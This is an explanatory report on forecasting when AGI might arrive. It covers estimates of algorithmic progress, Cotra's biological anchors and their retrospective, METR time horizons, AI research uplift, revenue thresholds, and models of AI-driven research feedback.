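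They then compared Transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the design that most language models used before 2017. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly poor level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of large training runs in 2023, gave a 352-fold advantage. The switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study for the same period.

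These findings conflict with the view, which Genewein and colleagues repeat, that progress comes mostly from many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looks like steady discovery may come from developers using one old discovery at ever larger scales. But the extrapolation is very large, since the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the total is sensitive to small changes in the fit. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold.

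If the compute savings from new methods grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, which implies zero progress. A forecaster who uses the 63% figure would expect algorithmic gains even if nobody invented a new method.

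Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this problem is small for companies' internal figures because they probably measure progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so most of the measured gain must come from new methods. Outsiders can't check this because companies haven't published the comparisons.

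Better data accounts for much of the rest. Patel and Han found larger gains from new text collections than from new training recipes. From 2019 to 2025, efficiency rose 1.24-fold a year from recipes alone, 1.51-fold from data alone and 1.57-fold from both together. The combined gain over the six years was about 15-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would give over 40-fold. Their rate is much lower than the others partly because their runs were too small to benefit fully from methods that work best at scale. They also left out synthetic data, which may be one of the larger improvements.

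A model can also appear efficient because it learned from a stronger "teacher" model, a process called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Developers also don't learn how to build a better model by copying an existing one, so distillation speeds up those who are catching up more than those at the frontier.

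*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. It finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This rate is useful for estimating how soon smaller developers will match today's best models, but it is probably too high for forecasting when the best models will reach AGI. Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, and putting them back only lowered their estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold. But developers don't always disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have remained in the sample.

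Training after pretraining also accounts for a large part of recent progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining. Their index scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. This suggests that about half of the improvement came from outside pretraining, though some of it could come from extra compute for reinforcement learning or longer answers. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models.

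A gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A forecaster interested in the Automated Coder could therefore get a different rate of progress from one interested in mathematics. Developers also put more effort into skills they can test, so progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on other work.

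The table shows how far apart the estimates are:

| Study | Models compared | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models, mainly since 2023 | 6-fold |
| MIRI | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Old and new methods, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold |
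| Patel and Han | Recipes and text collections, small runs | 1.57-fold |

The two lowest figures come from experiments that leave out reinforcement learning, and the highest includes gains from catching up by distillation. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that progress from all stages of training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It seems fairly safe to say that methods at the frontier have improved several-fold a year, but the evidence doesn't support choosing confidently between 3-fold, 6-fold and 10-fold.

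### The identification problem

Outsiders can't observe the quality of a developer's methods, so they measure a model's capability, estimate its compute, and attribute whatever compute doesn't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. If outsiders overestimate the growth in compute, they will underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress, and vice versa.

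Suppose a forecaster compares two models released two years apart, and knows the older model's compute but overestimates the newer one's by a factor of ten. The estimate of annual compute growth is then too high by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the estimate of annual algorithmic progress is too low by the same factor. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests large errors of this kind happen. If both models' figures were ten times too high, the errors would cancel out in both growth estimates.

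The effect on total effective compute depends on where the algorithmic rate came from. In this example, compute really grew 5-fold over the two years and methods really improved 6-fold a year:

| | Training compute | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| True growth over two years | 5-fold | 36-fold | 180-fold |
| Rate inferred from capability | 50-fold | 3.6-fold | 180-fold |
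| Rate taken from an older study | 50-fold | 36-fold | 1,800-fold |

In the second row, the forecaster infers 180-fold growth in effective compute from the rise in capability, then divides it by the overestimated growth in training compute. This makes algorithmic progress look like 1.9-fold a year instead of 6-fold, but the total is still right. In the third row, the forecaster takes the correct 6-fold rate from an earlier paper and multiplies it by the inflated compute figure. Nothing offsets the error, so the total is ten times too high. At the true growth rate, that would bring the forecast date for AGI forward by almost 11 months. The error would be larger if the forecaster also extended the inflated growth in compute into the future.

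If the older study's rate were too low, that would offset part of the mistake. At 3-fold a year, the third total would be 450-fold. The forecast might then look reasonable even though both inputs were wrong.

If the rate is inferred from capability, errors in the newest model's compute don't affect the total, but errors in k still do. The best models gain 0.55 units a year, so effective compute grows about 26-fold a year if k is 0.168, 16-fold with the k from Llama 2, and almost 100-fold with the k from Llama 3.1. A forecaster who defines AGI by an index score can avoid this conversion by extending the capability trend directly, as long as compute and methods both keep improving at their past rates.

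### Why the split matters

If compute growth slows, forecasters need to know how much of the past growth in effective compute came from better methods, as well as the total. Suppose that AGI requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, which has been growing 26-fold a year. On that trend, AGI would arrive in just over two years. Now suppose that training compute stops growing today but methods keep improving at the same rate as before. If that rate was 6-fold a year, AGI would take 3.9 years. If it was only 3-fold, and compute growth accounted for the rest of the 26-fold total, AGI would take 6.3 years. Two forecasters who agree on the total growth rate and on how much effective compute AGI requires could therefore disagree by more than two years about the effect of a chip shortage.

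Even these dates are probably too early, because finding better methods takes compute too. *my picture of the present in ai* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, and lists compute for experiments and researchers' labour among the inputs to that work. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Conversely, a method that helps only in large runs may look worthless in a small test.

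Scale-dependent methods would make the slowdown worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that example, if compute stops growing, capability soon stops rising, however good the algorithms become. But the paper also points out that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to do them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, as university laboratories already do.

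A limit on the size of training runs would slow progress less than a limit on all research compute. Final training runs account for a minority of research spending, so a developer could keep them at their present size and use new chips for experiments. A shortage of chips would limit both final runs and experiments.

Recent results give some reason to think that AI capabilities can keep improving without much larger training runs. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Similarly, Sam McCandlish attributes Anthropic's recent gains largely to better algorithms. However, developers' total compute grew quickly throughout this period. They could run more experiments and generate more synthetic data each year even when their final runs stayed the same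 size, so nobody has yet seen how fast methods improve when research compute stops growing.

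## How much would be enough: setting the threshold for AGI

Forecasters can use growth in effective compute to predict when AGI will arrive only if some amount of it is enough to produce AGI. They estimate that amount from related quantities called anchors. The best-known early anchors came from biology. Newer ones are the length of tasks that models can complete, the revenue they bring in, and how much they speed up programmers.

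### Doubts that scaling is enough

Many researchers doubt that any amount of compute would be enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

One argument for this view is that many recent gains came from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score, while work such as choosing a research direction is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks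 from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The survey question was about "current approaches", but the premise behind compute-based forecasts is about effective compute, which grows when methods improve, so someone could agree with the 76% and still accept the premise. There is also little sign of a plateau. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. These replies work well against the claim that progress is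 about to stop, but less well against the claim that one necessary skill will stay missing, because an overall index can rise quickly while a single skill lags.

A forecast can represent this doubt with a probability, q, that present methods never reach AGI, even with the usual kind of improvements:

**P(AGI by t) = (1 − q) × P(R ≤ E(t)) + q × P(another route by t)**

As before, R is the effective compute required for AGI and E(t) is the effective compute available, but R now applies only if present methods can reach AGI. In the earlier example, effective compute grows tenfold a year and R is between ten times and a million times today's level. If there is no other route to AGI, the median arrival date is 3.8 years away when q is 10% and 4.6 years away when q is 30%. When q is 50%, the probability that AGI has arrived takes six years to reach 50%, and when q is higher, it never reaches 50%.

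The survey doesn't justify setting q at 76%, because that figure is the share of respondents who think these methods are unlikely to produce AGI, not the probability that they won't. Those respondents may expect AGI to come from a different method, so a sceptic should also estimate when another method might succeed. Leaving out that estimate amounts to assuming that AGI will never arrive if these methods fail.

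### The Biological Anchors report

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In her 2020 report, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* discusses, Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train a model as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute.

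For the first step, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to count the computation that had gone into producing it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the resulting weights and central estimates:

| Anchor | Weight | Requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 |
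| Genome | 10% | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 |
| More than any anchor implies | 10% | No estimate |

The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs from birth to age 32. The first estimate came to about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra considered this too low, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. It would also have meant a substantial chance that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, could produce transformative AI.

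The evolution anchor covers all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one computed as much per second as a nematode worm.

The three neural network anchors assume that the model needs about as much computation per second of experience as the brain does. A second of experience is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. The total is then

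**Training compute ≈ operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples**

The number of parameters is estimated from the amount of processing the brain does, and scaling laws then give the number of training examples. Cotra called the seconds per example the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is short for predicting the next word, but could be months for running a company. Cotra used three ranges: up to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million seconds (12 days), and a million to a billion seconds (32 years). She called it her largest source of uncertainty. In the table, each thousandfold increase in horizon raises the compute requirement about 300-fold.

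The genome anchor also starts from the brain's processing speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It assumes each example lasts years, just as evolution tests a genome over an animal's life.

The weights, added up from the smallest requirement, reached half of the total within the medium-horizon anchor. The median requirement was therefore roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 100 billion times the compute used to train GPT-3. The last 10% of the weight represented the chance that every anchor was far too low, which is one way to allow for the sceptics' doubt.

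David Roodman criticised this way of combining the anchors in a review written in April 2020 and discussed in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. In Bayesian reasoning, two normal distributions for the same quantity combine into a narrower one centred between them. If the lifetime and evolution anchors were equally precise measurements of the requirement, the combined estimate would be near 10^34.5, which is unlikely under either anchor. Cotra's weighted average keeps both extremes. That makes sense if the anchors are rival theories, at most one of which is right, but not if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing.

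For the second step, Cotra projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after falling by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

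Together these mean that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Cotra expected faster growth before then. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that the model gave about 15% by 2036, and that these figures were close to her overall view.

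### Yudkowsky's objection and the retrospective

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that comparisons with biology are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive, because brains and computers use resources so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI had to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected somebody to find a new approach that would make such calculations irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could by 1920, but that change can't be described as a steady improvement in the efficiency of older machines.

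Epoch AI's summary of the report suggests a reply to the first point. Training one giant model with 2020 methods is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a "soft upper bound", which new approaches would bring forward. On this reading, though, the report gives a latest plausible date rather than a best guess.

Scott Alexander revisited the argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come mostly from compute and measurable gains in efficiency, and he thinks no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described has appeared. But he now considers Yudkowsky basically right that AGI would come before the 2050s, whether existing methods succeeded quickly or researchers found a replacement.

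Alexander's account of the error relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data and found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, but had ignored the growing length of training runs. Their big mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year (which presumably includes the fast growth Cotra expected before 2025), but it grew 10.7-fold.

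Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on the study of image classifiers that found efficiency improving 68% a year. She lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error, and the choice of study for the rest.

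The forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The median requirement is 11 powers of ten above GPT-3. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that gap in about 20 years, by 2040, while growth of 10.7-fold would take under 11 years, until early 2031. When Crox ran Davidson's full model with Epoch AI's numbers, it gave 2030. Making the requirement a thousand times larger would add only three years at the faster rate, which is why Alexander thinks the odd anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the answer.

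The figures for 2026 give similar or earlier dates. Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have improved 3-fold a year since 2020, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, and the largest run would reach the equivalent of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in late 2030. If they have improved 6-fold a year, the equivalent is 4 × 10^31 FLOP, and the largest run would reach 3 × 10^34 in autumn 2028. In either case, developers have already passed the lifetime anchor without producing AGI in the strict sense, so forecasters should now give that anchor little or no weight.

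Alexander notes that 2030 fits current opinion, but this is weak support because the people who hold that opinion have been watching the same trends. The corrected model also still assumes that around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP is enough, which nothing since 2020 has tested. The retrospective shows that Cotra's method was sensitive to an input she had barely studied. According to Alexander, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed this weakness at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, another early reviewer, objected that the model treated important growth rates as fixed numbers, which made it overconfident. A wide distribution for algorithmic progress would have put much more than 8% of the probability before 2030.

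### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a threshold based on human writing instead of the brain. If an expert judge couldn't distinguish a model's work from a person's over the length of text a job requires, the model could presumably do the job. The scaling law gives a way to calculate how much text a judge would need, because the avoidable part of a model's loss determines how fast an ideal judge gathers evidence. Halving that part of the loss doubles the length of text needed.

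With the corrected constants for DeepMind's scaling law, Chinchilla's avoidable loss is 0.157 per token. An ideal judge would need about 29 tokens to reach odds of 99 to 1 that Chinchilla wrote a passage. Fooling the same judge for ten times as many tokens would take about 400,000 times the compute. Epoch AI adjusts for the fact that real judges are less perceptive.

Epoch AI treats the Direct Approach's result as an upper bound, because a model could be good enough for a job long before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's. But the forecaster still has to choose the length of text. The calculation also uses only pretraining loss, so it misses much of the progress since 2024. OpenAI's o3, for example, was far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

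### Time horizons

METR's time horizon gives forecasters a trend to extend without any comparison to brains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

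**P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))**

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function also used for the capabilities index. A model doesn't always have a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

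Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR introduced the measure. They found a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table extends both rates from there:

| Horizon required | Date if it doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
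|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | September 2029 | June 2032 |

Forecasters disagree about which row to use. Alexander reports a guess from the AI Futures Project that AI could start to improve itself seriously at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. He doubts that a horizon of years is necessary, because people can divide most projects into shorter tasks and staff often leave before a long project ends. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. A model that handled long projects as reliably as the best people would have no measurable limit, so its horizon could become infinite while its abilities were still finite. If each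 doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

METR gives several reasons why a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that AI can do any eight-hour job. The people METR times are new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and horizons differ widely between fields. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the many readers who take METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

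Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he extrapolated from capability scores were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If real-work horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks the delay is longer, because OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. However, some of the tasks given to models at work may be impossible or badly described, and if more than a fifth of them are, no model can reach 80%. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

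The horizons are also uncertain. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, the horizon would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress.

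Extending the trend also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement. The trend on any of these charts may therefore look straight partly because of the scale used.

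### Uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a group's work. Lifland and colleagues now prefer it to time horizons for forecasting the Automated Coder, because they think the uplift at that milestone is easier to estimate. But current uplift is difficult to measure.

Surveys of Anthropic's employees give the highest figures. According to Lifland and colleagues, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for all labour in AI research and development, so the figure for coding alone would probably be higher.

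Experiments have given lower figures. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this range is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk working without it.

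This selection effect can be large. Suppose AI speeds up half of developers by a factor of 1.1 and the other half by a factor of 2. The typical uplift (the geometric mean) is then 1.48. If developers in the second group are only a fifth as likely to join the experiment as those in the first, the measured uplift falls to 1.22.

METR has also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests. Because Anthropic used this survey to argue that its model's abilities were limited, errors in employee surveys don't necessarily overstate what a model can do.

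If employees always exaggerate the gain (uplift minus 1) threefold, their answers overstate the uplift but still give the correct growth rate of the gain. For example, an answer of 4 would mean a true uplift of 2. The growth rate is wrong only if the exaggeration changes, as it would if employees became more excited with each new model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids some of these problems by estimating the pace of progress itself. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI. This isn't directly comparable with a survey answer of 1.7, because progress also depends on compute for experiments, so making researchers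 1.7 times as productive would speed it up by less than that. The same update extends the trend in self-reported uplift, which reaches the level of the Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028.

### Revenue

Revenue gives a third way to set the threshold. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. It extends this relationship to the revenue it guesses such a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder.

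Revenue is easier to check than a survey answer, and it reflects whether customers find AI useful for messy work outside a test. But it depends on prices, competition and how much compute a company reserves for its customers. The threshold is still a guess. If revenue grows sixfold a year, changing the threshold by a factor of ten moves the forecast date by about 15 months.

Lifland and colleagues got similar dates for the Automated Coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which somewhat encouraged them. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admits that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

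### A date from three numbers

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a simple version of the uplift calculation with Kokotajlo's median inputs. Current coding uplift, u, was 2. The gain, u − 1, doubled every d = 5 months. The Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift, A, of 20. The waiting time is then

**T = d × log₂((A − 1) ÷ (u − 1))**

The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

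The two less certain inputs came partly from judgement. The survey figures imply that the gain doubled about every 2 months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the survey coincided with Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. The threshold of 20 was lowered from the 32 in the group's full model, which doesn't allow for AIs completing coding tasks less efficiently than people.

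The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | New value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Current uplift (2) | 4 | September 2027 |
| | 1.7 | August 2028 |
| | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time (5 months) | 2.5 months | July 2027 |
| | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| | 10 months | March 2030 |
| Threshold (20) | 10 | December 2027 |
| | 32 | September 2028 |
| | 40 | October 2028 |

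The forecast is most sensitive to proportional errors in the doubling time. Doubling that time adds 21 months to the forecast, while doubling the threshold adds only 5. Halving the current gain, from an uplift of 2 to one of 1.5, also adds 5 months.

Current uplift affects the forecast most across the range of published estimates. Using the low end of METR's experiment instead of Anthropic's survey delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by 31 months, mainly because an uplift of 1.04 is a gain of only 0.04, which must double more than four times to reach 1. Better measurements of current uplift would therefore narrow the forecast more than further debate about the threshold.

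The inputs can also be wrong together. If the uplift is 4 and its gain doubles every 3.5 months, the forecast is May 2027. If the uplift is 1.04 and its gain doubles every 10 months, the forecast is January 2034.

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, although AI that speeds up research should shorten it. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the Automated Coder would arrive about 3 months earlier. AI would reach a time horizon of ten work years almost a year earlier, because that takes more than twice as many doublings.

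## From trends to a probability distribution over dates

A growth rate and a threshold give a single date. To get a probability for every date, a forecaster has to replace at least one of those numbers with a range.

### A worked example

Suppose that training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12.9-fold, or 1.11 powers of ten, a year. Suppose also that the forecaster's central guess is that AGI will take 6 powers of ten (a million times) more effective compute than today's level, and that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 powers of ten. About two-thirds of the probability then lies between 3 and 9 powers of ten above today's level.

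The probability that AGI arrives within t years is

**P(AGI by t) = Φ((1.11t − 6) ÷ 3)**

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. The probability reaches 50% when 1.11t = 6, which is after 5.4 years. After three years, effective compute has gained 3.33 powers of ten. That is 0.89 standard deviations short of the central guess, so the probability is about 19%. The table compares this with a case in which algorithms improve 6-fold a year:

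| | Algorithms 3-fold a year | Algorithms 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Median | 5.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 90th percentile | 8.9 years | 7.0 years |
| Chance within three years | 19% | 28% |

These inputs are illustrative. The growth rates resemble published estimates, but nobody has measured the centre or the spread of the requirement. The spread strongly affects the probability of early dates. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, the median in the first column would still be 5.4 years, but the chance within three years would fall from 19% to 0.4%. The bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 also gives a 2% chance that the requirement is already below today's level, and no chance that AGI never arrives.

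The formula works because only the requirement is uncertain. When several inputs are uncertain, forecasters usually use Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. In the first column, draws of 4.1, 7.5 and 9.0 powers of ten would give arrival after 3.7, 6.8 and 8.1 years. After 10,000 draws, the middle date is the median, and about 19% of the dates fall within three years. The random error in that 19% is about 0.4 percentage points, so more draws would add little precision.

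A forecaster who can't choose between 3-fold and 6-fold can have the program pick one at random for each draw. The median is then 4.8 years and the chance within three years is 23%. The draws should also reflect correlations between inputs. For example, a chip shortage would slow both training and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the program draws the two growth rates independently, it will produce two slow rates or two fast rates too rarely, and the range of dates will be too narrow.

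### When AI speeds up AI research

The example assumes constant growth, but AI that helps with AI research raises the growth rate. If algorithmic progress starts at 3-fold a year and speeds up by another 20% of that initial pace with each tenfold rise in effective compute, the median falls from 5.4 years to 4.4. The 10th percentile moves only about two months earlier, but the 90th moves from 8.9 years to 6.4 because the feedback has had longer to build up.

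Many models of this feedback use an equation from the economics of innovation:

**growth rate of A = k × W^λ ÷ A^β**

A is the gain from better algorithms so far, W is research input, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra input speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

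If W grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. But if AI does some of the research, W depends on A. Suppose W is proportional to A^φ. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λφ − β). If λφ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, even with a fixed supply of chips, which researchers call a software-only singularity. If λφ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer and the growth rate falls toward zero.

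If the exponent is 0.15, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. No real process can keep accelerating this way forever, so some limit that the equation omits must eventually apply.

Models of this kind differ mainly in what they count as research input. Tom Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Biological Anchors, splits AI research into many tasks. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model estimates the effective compute needed for AGI from comparisons with the brain, then estimates how much less would automate the first 20% of tasks. As AI takes over more tasks, research input rises and algorithms improve faster. Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same approach and, with its median parameters, gives 2034 as the date for AGI.

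The gap between 20% and 100% matters because the remaining human tasks limit how fast research can go. If AI does its share of the work instantly, research goes at most twice as fast when people must do half of the work, and at most ten times as fast when they must do a tenth.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model uses time horizons instead of brains to set the threshold. In simplified form, its research input is

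**W = research taste × experiments**

Experiments depend on coding labour and on compute. AI that writes code lets a company carry out experiments faster, until it runs short of chips. AI with better research taste chooses better experiments, so the company learns more from each one.

To forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, the group extends METR's time-horizon trend and guesses how long a horizon would be enough. This determines how much effective compute is needed. The date then depends on how fast compute and researchers' labour grow, how much AI speeds up the research, and whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

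The next stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is short if AI already has good research taste when coding is automated, and long if a lack of chips for experiments slows the company.

In the last stage, AI does all the research. Better coding adds little by then, so an intelligence explosion depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which the model captures by comparing λφ with β. In the simulations, outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an explosion that stalls until the company gets more compute.

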